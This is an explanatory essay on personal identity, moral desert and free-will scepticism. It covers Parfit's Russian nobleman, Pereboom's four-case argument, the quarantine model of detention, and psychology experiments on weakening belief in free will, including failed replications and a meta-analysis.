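If desert faded in exact proportion to connectedness, it would fade quickly. With 90% of connections surviving each year, as in the example of the boy who smokes, a murderer would deserve less than half the original punishment after seven years. Parfit did not propose such a formula, and other philosophers have found ways to avoid the result. Mott explains in *Statutes of limitations and personal identity* that Walter Glannon accepts that responsibility requires some connectedness but thinks the necessary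 amount is so low that ordinary changes make no difference. Andrew Khoury counts only the connections that make up the motives behind the act. On his view, a murderer who has changed his religion and his friends but kept his old hatreds would be as responsible as ever.

The prizewinner has also become a much better man, which makes it hard to tell why people would excuse him. Suppose the youth had instead grown into a cruel old man equally unlike his younger self. He would have just as few connections to the brawl, but many people would be less willing to excuse him. Some of their leniency towards the prizewinner probably comes from admiration, or from the thought that he has already reformed.

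Even if a person comes to deserve less punishment for a crime over time, a court could still lock them up if they are dangerous now, as a free-will sceptic would also allow. Punishing old crimes might also deter other people, provided they care what happens to their own later selves.

### The Russian nobleman's promise

Parfit thought that promises might also weaken as the connections between a person's earlier and later selves weaken. He treated the person who makes a promise differently from the person who receives it. Someone can easily promise to help a friend and all the friend's later selves, just as they can promise to help the friend's children. But if nobody can make a promise on another person's behalf, it is less clear that people can bind their own later selves.

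His main example is a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. The nobleman is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, revocable only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

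In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. But Parfit thought the wife might reasonably believe her husband could not release her, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and he is no longer there to release her.

Adams tests this explanation by reversing the politics. In this version, the couple are arch-conservatives when young, and the husband makes his wife promise never to let him give land to the peasants. Years later they have become liberals and want to give it away. Adams thinks she is free to sign the land over. The husband has changed as much as Parfit's nobleman did, so if the disappearance of his younger self made a promise impossible to cancel, she would still be bound.

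Parfit could reply that the second promise was a bad one, or that the wife has changed too much for it to bind her. So Adams changes the story again, and the wife makes the same promise to her late father-in-law, who left them the land. This time Adams thinks she would feel some obligation, even if the peasants' needs outweigh it. The promise is just as bad and she has changed just as much, so neither reply explains why she feels bound to her father-in-law and not to her husband's younger self.

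Adams concludes that we side with Parfit's nobleman mainly because we share his ideals, and that the promise made by the nobleman's wife is more like a solemn vow about what their lives stand for. Adams's examples rely on intuitions that some readers may not have, but they do show that a change of character is not, by itself, much like a death. There is also a practical reason for promises to survive such changes. People often ask for a promise because they fear the other person will change. Adams mentions thirty-year mortgages, and no bank would offer one if the debt shrank as the borrower's personality changed.

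### Experiments on giving

If people expect to be less connected to their future selves, they may give away more of their future money. Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013), in *Selfless giving*, asked 125 American adults online to divide a $6 prize between themselves and the charity Save the Children. Each had a one in four chance of winning and would receive the money in a week or in a year. Among those who would wait a year, people who felt less connected to their future selves gave more, with a correlation of −0.26 between connectedness and giving. Among those who would wait a week, the correlation was close to zero.

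The researchers then tried to change how connected 155 adults felt to their future selves. They used the reading passages and the task of finding two or ten reasons, both from Bartels and Urminsky's work on patience. People led to expect change in themselves gave significantly more of the money due in a year, but not of the money due in a week.

A third experiment repeated this with 140 students at Columbia University, using only the reading passage, and found the same pattern. It also confirmed the earlier result on patience. Students who had read about change chose to wait for a larger sum 18.0 times on average, compared with 21.6 for the others. Among students dividing money due in a year, the less patient ones gave more to charity.

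These results support only half of what Parfit reported about himself. Participants donated money that their future selves would otherwise have received, so they might have given more only because they cared less about those selves. If expecting to change had made them care more about other people in general, they should also have given away more of next week's money, but they didn't. The Tibetan monastics, who denied a lasting self but mostly kept their medicine, also showed little sign of wider generosity.

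In their last study, Bartels and colleagues asked adults in Chicago to list ten people close to them and to imagine dividing $155 between one of these people now and themselves in the future. The final analysis included only 68 of the original 199 participants, mostly because others did not return for the second part. When people felt more connected to the friend than to their future self, they gave the friend between $10 and $20 more than they kept, according to Chicago Booth's *Feeling Generous?*. Averaged over all participants, differences in connectedness correlated strongly (0.71) with how much people gave across the 21 decisions. But among those who rated connectedness first, the typical correlation within one person's choices was only 0.10, so connectedness did little to predict what any one person would do.

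### Experiments on punishment

Psychologists have tested whether other people think as Parfit did about the prizewinner, though no survey can show whether his claim about what people deserve is true. In *How Many of Us are There?* (2014), Tierney, Howard and colleagues had 182 people online read the same kind of passage about change or stability. They then asked them to imagine that they had cheated in an exam, either a week or a year ago, that someone had just found out, and to choose a punishment from 1 (none) to 6 (the most the school allowed). People who had read about change chose less punishment for cheating a year ago, but not for cheating a week ago.

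Tierney and colleagues asked another 132 people how anxious they would be about a root canal in a week or a year. The same reading about change had no detectable effect on their answers. So people can treat the person who cheated a year ago as partly someone else and still expect to feel next year's pain themselves.

People may welcome an excuse for their own cheating, but Mott's participants judged somebody else. In the first of five studies, 275 people read about John, who drove home drunk without hitting anything. The police identified him from a video between one day and thirty years later. The longer the delay, the less people agreed that he should be punished. They also rated him as less connected to the man who had driven drunk, and these ratings statistically explained part of the effect. But their views on whether John had a right to stop worrying about arrest predicted their answers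 about punishment much more strongly. In a second study, 277 people showed a similar decline when a friend criticised John instead.

Mott's other studies kept the delay fixed and varied whether the person had changed. In the story, John shoplifts a music player in his first year of college, and someone discovers the theft four years after he graduates. By then he has either stayed the same or changed, from a punk into a sports-loving "jock" or the other way round. In a group of 245 people, participants were less willing to endorse a friend's criticism of John if he had changed. In a separate group of 242, they were also less willing to endorse his arrest and punishment if he had changed.

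Kevin Tobia found in 2015 that people are more inclined to say someone is still the same person after a change for the better than after a change for the worse. One of his examples was Parfit's Russian nobleman. This complicates Parfit's explanation of the prizewinner, because people might see a reformed man as the same man and still want to excuse him. Mott therefore asked 249 people whether John had become a better person. They thought he had improved when he turned from a punk into a jock, but not when he turned from a jock into a punk, and their views about improvement did not explain why they wanted less punishment when he had changed.

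Participants rated how connected John was to his past after saying whether he should be punished, so some may have called him disconnected because they had already decided to let him off. The experiments do show that a change of character can reduce the punishment people endorse, even when the change has no obvious connection to the crime. It is less certain that judgements about connectedness cause this reduction.

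Mott repeated his own study of 242 people almost exactly, this time with 249, and found the same reduction in punishment. Bartels and colleagues also replicated their own main result in their third giving experiment. Mott's findings agree with the exam study but do not replicate it, because he varied the description of the wrongdoer rather than people's beliefs about how much everyone changes.

Long prison sentences raise a further problem because a prisoner may change a great deal while serving one. *Self-Connectedness and Punishment over Time*, from the psychology society ISSEP, describes a project Mott planned for 2025 and 2026, with 1,000 participants, on how connectedness affects the length of sentence people choose. A pilot study suggested that it may matter whether people look ahead from a young defendant's recent crime or back at a middle-aged defendant's old one.

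## Desert, resentment and punishment without libertarian free will

Parfit thought the prizewinner might no longer deserve punishment at ninety for what he did at twenty. Free-will sceptics think he never deserved it, even on the morning after the brawl. Galen Strawson and Derk Pereboom developed two of the best-known modern arguments for this conclusion.

### Responsibility for one's own character

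Galen Strawson's *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) is about responsibility so strong that it would at least make sense to suppose that God could justly send some people to hell for ever. The example has the same purpose as the all-knowing judge who punishes people after death. Many atheists have believed in this kind of responsibility.

Strawson argues that people who act for reasons do what they do because of the way they are mentally. A burglar, for example, robs a house because he wants money and cares little about the people who live there. Strawson then argues that the burglar can be ultimately responsible for the burglary only if he is ultimately responsible for some of what he is like. For that, he must have chosen to be that way, consciously and for reasons. He might have decided at eighteen to stop caring about other people because caring held him back. But he made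 that decision using values he already had, so to be ultimately responsible he must have chosen those values too, using still earlier ones. He would have had to complete an infinite series of choices, which nobody can do.

In a simpler version of the argument, Strawson says that people start out with a character that comes from heredity and early experience. They can change it, but how they try to change and how well they succeed depend on the character they already have. Chance may also play a part, but nobody is responsible for chance. He concludes that punishing people for their actions is ultimately no more just than punishing them for the colour of their hair.

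Some philosophers have accepted that responsibility requires people to create their own characters, and concluded that people do create them. Kant held that a man must have made himself good or evil, since otherwise he could not be responsible for being either. Nietzsche compared the idea to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The American libertarian Robert Kane proposes more modestly that people shape themselves through undetermined struggles between duty and desire. Strawson asks why someone whose struggles turn out well isn't merely lucky.

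Compatibilists reject the second step. They think the burglar is responsible, however he became a man who robs houses, as long as he did not act because of something like a threat, a hypnotist's command or a compulsion to steal. Strawson agrees that people can be responsible in this sense, but he thinks this is not enough to make punishment ultimately just. Many compatibilists readily admit this, but say that nothing real could meet Strawson's standard, so it isn't worth worrying about. He answers that most people have this standard in mind. He reports that only two of the students he had discussed the argument with in fifteen years rejected it, but students who have just heard their teacher's argument are not a fair sample of the public.

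McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, objects that arguments like Strawson's assume what they need to prove, that responsible people must be the ultimate source of their own characters. Compatibilists deny this. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, adds that common sense partly supports the requirement and partly contradicts it. For example, we blame a cruel man without asking whether he chose to become cruel, but we may hesitate when we hear about his childhood.

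### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

Pereboom tries to give compatibilists a reason to accept the premise that McKenna says Strawson assumed. He does not rely on the claim that the burglar could not have walked past the house. In 1969, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt cast doubt on whether such a claim matters to responsibility. In his example, Jones shoots Smith for reasons of his own. Black, who also wanted Smith shot, had secretly arranged to take control of Jones if Jones was about to back out, but never had to intervene. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Many philosophers now think that responsibility depends on where an act comes from rather than on whether the agent had an alternative.

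Pereboom describes four versions of a murder. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and he meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed for responsibility. He acts in character, and no irresistible desire drives him. On reflection, he endorses the desire he acts on. He would respond sensibly to different reasons, and he can generally use moral reasons to control his behaviour.

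In the first case, neuroscientists created Plum and use a radio-like device to produce his thoughts from moment to moment, including the reasoning that leads him to kill. In the second, they cannot control him directly, but they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, which causes him to make the same decision. In the third, his family and community gave him the same character through strict training when he was too young to resist it. In the fourth, he had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true.

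Most people think Plum is not to blame in the first case. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other, because in all four his decision results from factors beyond his control. So if he doesn't deserve blame in the first case, he doesn't deserve it in the fourth, and neither does anyone else if determinism is true.

Compatibilists can answer with what philosophers call a soft-line reply, which identifies a difference between the cases. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) gives such a reply to the first case. If the scientists produce all of Plum's thoughts, there may be no intentional action of his to blame him for. But Pereboom could begin with the second case, in which Plum has thought for himself since childhood. Compatibilists might then appeal to the scientists'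 intentions, which defenders of the argument think are irrelevant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a freak burst of radiation had changed the infant Plum's brain in exactly the same way, it is hard to see why he would deserve more blame.

McKenna advises compatibilists not to rely on such differences, because Pereboom can usually adjust the story to remove them. McKenna instead takes a hard line, accepting that the four cases are alike and working through them in reverse order. In the fourth case, Plum had a normal childhood, feels guilt and gratitude, and understands what other people expect of him. Anyone undecided about determinism should think that he may well be responsible. If the cases are alike, they should think the same about the Plum whose thoughts come from the neuroscientists.

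McKenna claims to have shown only that Plum is not obviously innocent, not that he is responsible in any of the cases. He admits that starting from the first case gives Pereboom some advantage. Someone who is certain that the remote-controlled Plum is innocent has a good reason to become a sceptic. If they are more certain that ordinary murderers deserve blame, they have a reason to take the hard line instead.

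Pereboom's four cases do not challenge a libertarian who believes that determinism is false. Against libertarians, sceptics argue separately that chance gives nobody more control. Parfit, who also rejected desert whether or not determinism is true, told Cogito that one argument for defending it was useless. The argument is that people do deserve punishment, that they could not deserve it if determinism were true, and that determinism must therefore be false. Parfit objected that nobody who accepts the second premise can be sure of the first without already being sure that determinism is false. Knowing that God punishes people and is never unjust would support the first premise, but that is another metaphysical belief. Parfit's objection does not affect compatibilists, because they reject the second premise.

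### What a sceptic gives up

A sceptic who accepts these arguments has to give up retributivism, the view that punishment is justified because wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did. Parfit said that people who stop believing in desert won't think that a criminal's suffering is good, or that it matters less than an innocent person's. Suppose a burglar and the householder chasing him each fall and break a leg, and the ambulance has only one dose of morphine. A retributivist might say that the householder should have it because the burglar deserves his pain. A sceptic would have to decide on other grounds, such as who is in more pain.

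Sceptics can still call the burglary bad. Pereboom and Caruso, in *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, point out that people already judge some acts to be bad without blaming the agent. If a degenerative brain disease led a man to kill several people, the killings would be terrible even if he was not to blame for them.

The idea that the burglar ought to have walked past is harder to keep. If someone ought to do something only when he can do it, and determinism means that the burglar could not have walked past, then it seems false that he ought to have. Pereboom and Caruso think that sceptics might resist this conclusion, but that morality could do without judgements about what people ought to have done as long as it kept judgements of good and bad. This would still be a large change, because most ordinary criticism tells someone both that he did a bad thing and that he should have done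 something else.

Guilt is also at risk, because it seems to include the belief that one deserves blame. Critics worry that people who never felt guilty would have no reason to improve or to make peace with those they hurt. Pereboom and Caruso, following the philosopher Bruce Waller, answer that a burglar who feels deep sorrow about what he did may be just as determined to change as one who feels guilty. Similarly, gratitude may partly depend on believing that someone deserves praise, but people can be thankful for a small child's kindness, and take joy in it, without thinking the child deserves praise.

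### Whether resentment needs a justification

P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, thought that philosophers on both sides had misunderstood what blame depends on. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he pointed out that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will normally resent it only if they did it out of contempt. Resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference people show us. We drop it when we learn that someone slipped or was pushed, and we often don't feel it towards very young children or severely deranged people. Determinism would not mean that everyone had slipped or was deranged, so it gives us no reason of this kind to stop resenting people.

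Strawson also thought that people could not give up these attitudes altogether, whatever theory they believed. He described an alternative, the objective attitude, in which we treat someone as a case to manage, cure or train. We can do this for a while to escape the strain of involvement, but he thought that if we always did it, our lives would contain no real friendship or love. If we could choose whether to keep the attitudes, he argued, we should consider what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism would not settle that. On this view, the overall practice of holding people responsible neither has nor needs a metaphysical justification.

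Pereboom and Caruso accept that always taking the objective attitude might damage relationships, but deny that sceptics have to take it. A woman whose friend has betrayed her secret can feel hurt, disappointed and sad, tell her friend so, and resolve not to trust her again until she changes. These responses treat the friend as someone who can understand reasons, without implying that she deserves to suffer. Pereboom and Caruso think they may also be better for the friendship than resentment.

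This answers Strawson's fear of a cold and calculating life better than it answers his claim that resentment needs no justification. To answer that claim, a sceptic can appeal to excuses that people already accept. Plum did bear Ms White ill will, so if we stop blaming him when we learn that scientists programmed him, the reason seems to be that his ill will came from something beyond his control. If that is a good excuse, people who use it already accept a principle that may excuse everyone. A follower of Strawson would have to take McKenna's hard line and say that we should go on blaming the programmed Plum, or find some difference between him and an ordinary murderer.

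### Smilansky's case for the illusion

The Israeli philosopher Saul Smilansky agrees with the sceptics that nobody has libertarian free will, but thinks it would be a mistake to tell people so. In *Free Will*, he argues that his position, which he calls illusionism, follows from both the strengths and the weaknesses of P. F. Strawson's view. The website Information Philosopher quotes him as writing that "Humanity is fortunately deceived on the free will issue". On this view, people already hold the false beliefs, which mostly do good, so nobody needs to invent a lie.

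Smilansky (2024), in *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, criticises sceptics who think that people would be better off without believing in free will and moral responsibility. He argues that hardly any known society has done without these ideas, so nobody knows what would happen if one tried. He is especially worried about excuses, because we can't sensibly tell a man that it is vital not to steal and also that nobody will be able to blame him if he does. Someone who knows in advance that he will have this excuse may not try as hard to resist temptation. Psychologists have tried to test this prediction by weakening people's belief in free will.

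Smilansky also thinks that scepticism would make life poorer even if everyone still behaved well. He describes a mother who brings up her children through decades of poverty, at great personal sacrifice. Her children can be glad to have had her, as they might be glad of good weather. But if everything she did resulted from causes beyond her control, he thinks they can't give her real credit for it. Pereboom and Caruso's account of gratitude allows her children to be thankful and joyful, but they may also want to say that she deserves their thanks, and a sceptic cannot agree if this means basic desert.

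Smilansky's historical argument is weaker. He says the principle of punishing only those who freely did wrong is among humanity's greatest achievements, because many societies have punished whole families for one member's crime. But he also says those societies believed in individual control. The belief alone did not protect the innocent, so it is unclear how much protection they would lose without it. He could answer that this protection depends on people taking the belief seriously, which they can't do if they think it is false.

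Another difficulty is that illusionism seems to require the few people who know the truth to keep quiet about it, but Smilansky has been publishing books and articles about it for decades. This suggests that the illusion is not very fragile, or that he expects too few people to read philosophy for his work to weaken it, though it doesn't show that he is wrong about the illusion's benefits.

### Detaining a dangerous man

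Sceptics need to explain what the state may do about crime. Suppose a man has stabbed three strangers and is likely to attack more if he is free. A sceptic cannot justify locking him up on the grounds that he deserves it. Deterring other people is a possible reason, but Pereboom and Caruso don't want to rely on it because they worry that it could justify very harsh sentences, or framing an innocent man to set an example if the police failed to find the real attacker. They also doubt that punishing adults does much to teach them right from wrong, because most criminals already know what their society forbids.

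Their alternative justifies detention by comparing it to quarantine. Caruso points out in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model* that the state may isolate someone with a dangerous disease to protect others, even if that person caught it through no fault of their own. Likewise, the state may detain the attacker even if he is not to blame for being dangerous. The justification is the right to defend oneself and others, not a utilitarian calculation. People have this right only against those who threaten them, and it allows no more harm than protection requires.

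The state may therefore detain the attacker only if milder measures, such as monitoring, would not keep other people safe. His detention could last only as long as he remained dangerous, regardless of how bad the stabbings were, so it might end after two years or continue until he died. The state could not make his life more unpleasant than safety required, which would rule out the death penalty and most ordinary prisons. The staff should give high priority to keeping him reasonably comfortable and letting him pursue worthwhile projects.

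The state would also have to try to make him safe, just as it should treat the patients it quarantines. Pereboom and Caruso describe a programme in Vermont in which prisoners told a group what they had been thinking before, during and after a crime. The group helped them spot distorted thoughts, such as the idea that stealing cars isn't so bad. Of 28 men who took part, 50% later faced a new criminal charge, compared with 71% of 96 men who did not. After one year the figures were 25% and 46%. The treated group was small, though, and the men in it may already have been keener to change than the others.

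The American legal scholar Michael Corrado objected that the model treats criminals as if they were ill and ignores their ability to respond to reasons. Pereboom and Caruso answer that the Vermont programme addresses this ability directly, and that the state should try such methods first. If they fail, drugs that reduce uncontrollable anger might make the attacker more responsive to reasons. More invasive methods, such as brain electrodes, raise harder ethical questions, and Pereboom and Caruso find it attractive to leave the final choice to him.

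Most offenders are much less dangerous than this man. Pereboom and Caruso would not detain a non-violent shoplifter, even one who was certain to steal again, though they might allow monitoring. They compare driving through a stop sign to a common cold, and would allow a small fine, which could rise for repeat offences. Caruso also thinks the state should put more effort into preventing crime than into detaining criminals, as public health services try to stop epidemics before anyone needs quarantine. He would begin with causes such as poverty, abuse, addiction and homelessness.

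The quarantine model's most surprising result comes when a terrible crime leaves nobody in danger. Suppose a man murdered his aunt for her money thirty years ago, has no other relatives, and is now too frail to hurt anyone. The model gives the state no reason to detain him. Pereboom (2021), in *Crime Protection and Compassion*, now also defends a limited use of punishment to deter others, which might justify some penalty. But many people would want to punish the man even if nobody else ever heard about the punishment, and a sceptic has to say they are mistaken.

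### The innocent, the dangerous and the cost

Lavazza, Levin and Farina (2023), in *The Quarantine Model and its Limits*, describe the quarantine model as a denial of the idea of criminal justice. Several critics have argued that the model would also fail to protect people the present system protects.

John Lemos first considers the risk to innocent people. If criminals deserve detention no more than anyone else does, it seems unfair that they alone should bear the burden of preventing crime. Courts might then accept weaker evidence so that they could detain more dangerous people. Smilansky considers this gradual lowering of standards a more serious danger than the one in the famous example of a sheriff who frames an innocent man. If courts were only 80% sure of each detainee's guilt instead of 95% sure, about twenty of every hundred detainees would be innocent instead of about five.

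Pereboom and Caruso reply that the right to self-defence does not extend to people who are no threat. They also want the state to help offenders reform and reconcile with their victims, and innocent people have no victims to reconcile with. These answers explain why it would be wrong to detain someone the court knows is harmless. But Lemos's objection concerns people the court is unsure about, and the right to self-defence doesn't determine how sure the court must be. Pereboom and Caruso come close to admitting this when they say that standards of evidence might fall, though not by much, and that the milder treatment of detainees would make up for it.

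The second objection is that the state might detain people who have not yet done anything. If danger justifies detention, a past crime is only evidence of danger, and there may be other evidence. Pereboom and Caruso think there are strong reasons against such a policy. People have a right to liberty, governments would probably misuse the power, and the necessary tests could be very intrusive. The tests would also pick out many harmless people. Suppose one person in a thousand is going to commit a serious violent crime, and a brain scan correctly classifies 95% of those people and 95% of everyone else. If the state scanned a million people, the scan would pick out 950 of the 1,000 dangerous people and 49,950 harmless ones. If the state detained them all, fewer than one in fifty would have committed such a crime.

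A nearly perfect test would remove this problem. Pereboom and Caruso admit that their view might then allow the state to detain someone before any crime if nothing milder would work, but they think everyone would accept this in some cases. In their example, somebody has drugged a man against his will, and the drug makes him virtually certain to commit murder within a week. There is no antidote, and he is too strong for guards to follow him. Almost everyone would let the state lock him up for the week. The example shows that detention without a crime isn't always wrong. But the drug wears off after seven days, while a man with a dangerous brain might spend his life in custody for something he hasn't done. Retributivists can object that he doesn't deserve this, whereas Pereboom and Caruso can say only that he must pose a very great danger and that the state must treat him well.

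Smilansky's best-known objection is about how well the state would have to treat the people it detains. If nobody deserves to lose their freedom, the state wrongs all of them and owes them compensation. In *Hard Determinism and Punishment* (2011), he argues that sceptics must replace punishment with "funishment", in which detainees cannot leave but live as pleasantly as possible, which would be enormously expensive. On Vilhauer's account of the objection in *Deontology and Deterrence for Free Will Deniers*, the compensation would have to be so generous that detention would no longer deter anyone and would become a reason to commit crimes.

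Pereboom and Caruso answer that a sceptic cannot owe compensation on grounds of basic desert, because nobody basically deserves anything. They hold that detainees should have the chance to live fulfilling lives, but that this does not require housing them in five-star hotels. They add that the American prison system is already extremely expensive, and that a system that detained far fewer people need not cost more.

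Smilansky thinks the first part of this reply is a mistake. He argues that people start with a claim to be treated as innocent, and only desert can take that claim away. If nobody can deserve punishment, everyone keeps the claim, and locking them up remains unjust. Pereboom and Caruso can't easily dismiss this, because they also say fairness requires society to rehabilitate people it detains for its own benefit. But fairness may require much less than full compensation. We think a hospital should look after its quarantined cholera patients and send them home as soon as it can, but not that it must fully compensate them for being confined. The comparison gives weaker support for detaining someone who will never go home. Smilansky would keep punishment, but in *Pereboom on Punishment* (2017) he says we should admit how unjust and tragic it is.

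### Whether the law will follow

Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen predicted in *For the Law, Neuroscience Changes Nothing and Everything* (2004) that criminal law would eventually move away from retribution. They thought neuroscience would not contradict the law's official rules, which mostly depend on whether a defendant was rational enough to know what he was doing. People can be rational whether or not determinism is true. But Greene and Cohen thought the public supports these rules because it believes the mind is free from the causes that affect the brain. They expected this belief to weaken as neuroscientists explained the causes of behaviour in more detail, and they expected people to start judging punishment by its effects.

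Greene and Cohen illustrated their argument with Mr Puppet, a murderer whose genes and upbringing scientists had chosen so that he would turn out as he did. He is rational and knows that murder is a crime, so he meets the law's usual conditions for guilt. Many people will still feel he is a victim of the scientists. Greene and Cohen thought every criminal is like Mr Puppet, except that nobody designed the causes. Their argument resembles Pereboom's, but they used it to predict how people's feelings about punishment would change.

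The law may depend on free will more directly than Greene and Cohen supposed. In *United States v. Grayson* (1978), the US Supreme Court said that a deterministic view of human conduct was inconsistent with the principles underlying the country's criminal justice system. More than twenty years after their prediction, courts still take blame into account. English judges, for example, must consider an offender's culpability when they decide how serious an offence was. Greene and Cohen set no date, so this doesn't refute them, but there is little sign so far of the change they expected.

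The most famous neuroscientific evidence is also weaker than it first appears. In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to move whenever they felt like it. They reported intending to move about 200 milliseconds before they did, but electrical activity in their brains had begun building 350 to 400 milliseconds before that. John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues later used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, up to ten seconds before they were aware of deciding, but with only 60% accuracy. Some scientists concluded that conscious intentions do not cause actions.

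Pereboom and Caruso reject this conclusion, although they are sceptics. The early brain activity may be only an urge or a preparation to move, so a conscious decision could still cause the movement. When the experiment began, the volunteers had also consciously agreed to move at some point. A cook who has decided to make dinner does not make a conscious decision before every stir. Compatibilists and most libertarians also already accept that free acts have unconscious causes somewhere in their history.

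The Stanford neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky brought free-will scepticism to a much larger audience with his book *Determined* (2023). He traced behaviour back through the preceding seconds, days and years to a person's hormones, childhood, genes and culture, and argued that this history leaves no gap where free will could enter. Experiments like Libet's were not his main evidence. Like Pereboom and Caruso, he favours something like quarantine for dangerous people. In *Free Agents*, published the same year, the neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell argued that evolution has enabled animals to act for their own reasons, and that physics allows this. Compatibilists could accept nearly all of Sapolsky's biology. A full history of the burglar's brain would explain why he robbed the house, but we would still need an argument like Galen Strawson's or Pereboom's to show that he does not deserve blame for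 it.

Sapolsky also thinks that people have given up blame before and society was better for it. Europeans once persecuted people with epilepsy as witches, and in the twentieth century psychiatrists told mothers that they had caused their children's schizophrenia. Hardly anyone now thinks that these people deserved blame. This partly answers Smilansky's claim that no society has ever tried to live without holding people responsible. But the people who stopped blaming the mothers went on blaming others. They decided that these mothers were unlike people who really do harm their children, and a society of sceptics could not say that only the second group deserves blame.

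## What happens when people's belief in free will is weakened

Smilansky expects people who stop believing in free will to excuse themselves in advance and give in to temptation more often. Sceptics such as Pereboom and Caruso expect these people to lose interest in making wrongdoers suffer. Both could be right, because the same person might cheat more and punish less. Since 2008, psychologists have tested these predictions by weakening people's belief in free will and observing how they behave.

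In the standard experiment, researchers randomly assign volunteers to read either a text that denies free will or one about something else. Volunteers then say how far they agree with statements such as "People have complete free will", so that the researchers can check whether the text changed their answers. Finally, the volunteers do a task in which they can cheat, help or punish.

### The first experiments

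In their first experiment for *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) had 30 undergraduates read one of two passages. Half read a book passage by the Nobel-winning scientist Francis Crick, which claims that free will is an illusion and that most scientists know it. The others read part of a chapter on consciousness that doesn't mention free will. The students then had to do 20 sums in their heads. The experimenters told them that a fault in the program would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and that nobody would know whether they had pressed it, but the computer kept count. Students who had read the attack on free will let the answer appear 14 times on average, compared with 9.7 times for the others.

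In Vohs and Schooler's first experiment, students who did nothing were counted as cheating, so the text may only have made them passive. The researchers ran a second experiment, with 122 undergraduates in five groups, in which cheating took some effort. Some students read 15 determinist statements, such as "Ultimately, we are biological computers", and spent a minute on each. They then tried 15 exam problems, marked their own answers, shredded them and took a dollar for each answer they had marked correct, while the experimenter was out of the room. These students took more money than students who had read other statements, and more than students whose answers the experimenter marked.

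This evidence is weaker than it first looked. The researchers knew only how much money each session of two to five people took, so one or two students could have taken most of the extra. The original article also reported a p-value below 0.01 for the difference among the five groups. Vohs and Schooler corrected this to 0.068, which means that chance alone would produce differences this large about seven times in a hundred, and psychologists usually require fewer than five. The comparison between the determinist group and everybody else still met that standard, with a p-value of 0.01.

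Other early results were mixed. Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported in 2009 that weakening belief in free will made people more aggressive and less helpful, as Smilansky might fear. In 2014 Azim Shariff and colleagues reported that it made people recommend shorter prison sentences. As sceptics hope, such experiments reduced support for making offenders suffer for its own sake, but not necessarily for punishment meant to deter crime, according to *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* (Walton, Kirkland and Bastian, 2026).

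### Failed replications

In 2015 a large collaboration of psychologists published its attempts to repeat 100 experiments, and the work on cheating was the most widely cited of them. The team that repeated it found that Crick's passage changed neither belief in free will nor cheating, possibly because participants found the passage hard to follow. Buttrick, Aczel and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *Many Labs 5* with 621 people. Some did a close copy of the first cheating experiment, and the others had an easier text and a more reliable questionnaire.

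The changes made no difference. Across both versions, people who had read the attack on free will cheated only 0.08 standard deviations more (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.22), compared with 0.88 in the original experiment. But the text hadn't changed what people said they believed, so this result mainly counts against the text as a way of changing beliefs. Buttrick and colleagues also compared people by how strongly they believed in free will, ignoring which text they had read. Those with weaker belief were no more likely to cheat, which is stronger evidence against the idea behind the experiment.

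In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020) made five more attempts online. In two of them, 283 and 268 people read one of Crick's passages and took a 15-question test on paper. They then saw the answers and reported their scores, knowing nobody could check. Crick's attack on free will changed neither their beliefs nor the scores they reported, even when the researchers moved the belief questionnaire to the end in case it was weakening the effect.

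The fifth study is the most informative because this time the reading did change what people said they believed. Its 982 participants spent a minute on each of the 15 statements, as in the original experiment. Those who read determinist statements scored slightly lower, by 0.15 standard deviations, on the main scale of belief in free will. They then claimed an average of 9.88 correct answers, against 10.11 for the others. Allowing for chance, any increase in cheating was probably no more than about a fifth of a question.

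The incentive to cheat differed from that in the original study. Nadelhoffer and colleagues gave a $10 bonus only to the ten people with the highest scores, whereas the students in 2008 could take a dollar for every false claim. This difference might explain a smaller effect, but it less easily explains why there was no effect.

### Combining 145 experiments

In 2022, Oliver Genschow, Emiel Cracco and other psychologists, including Schooler, published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 145 of these experiments. Of these, 95 were unpublished, which matters because researchers often don't publish disappointing results.

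The table gives average effects in standard deviations. A negative number means that people who read or watched something against free will scored lower than the comparison group.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | After correction for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.33 to −0.31 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
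| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

The effect on belief is modest. After the reading, an average participant believed in free will about as much as someone at the 39th percentile of the comparison group. A text alone lowered belief by 0.18, while a text combined with statements lowered it by 0.79. But all the experiments that combined the two used a comparison group that had read arguments for free will, which makes the gap larger. The effect was also weaker when researchers measured belief at the end of the session, so it may fade within the hour.

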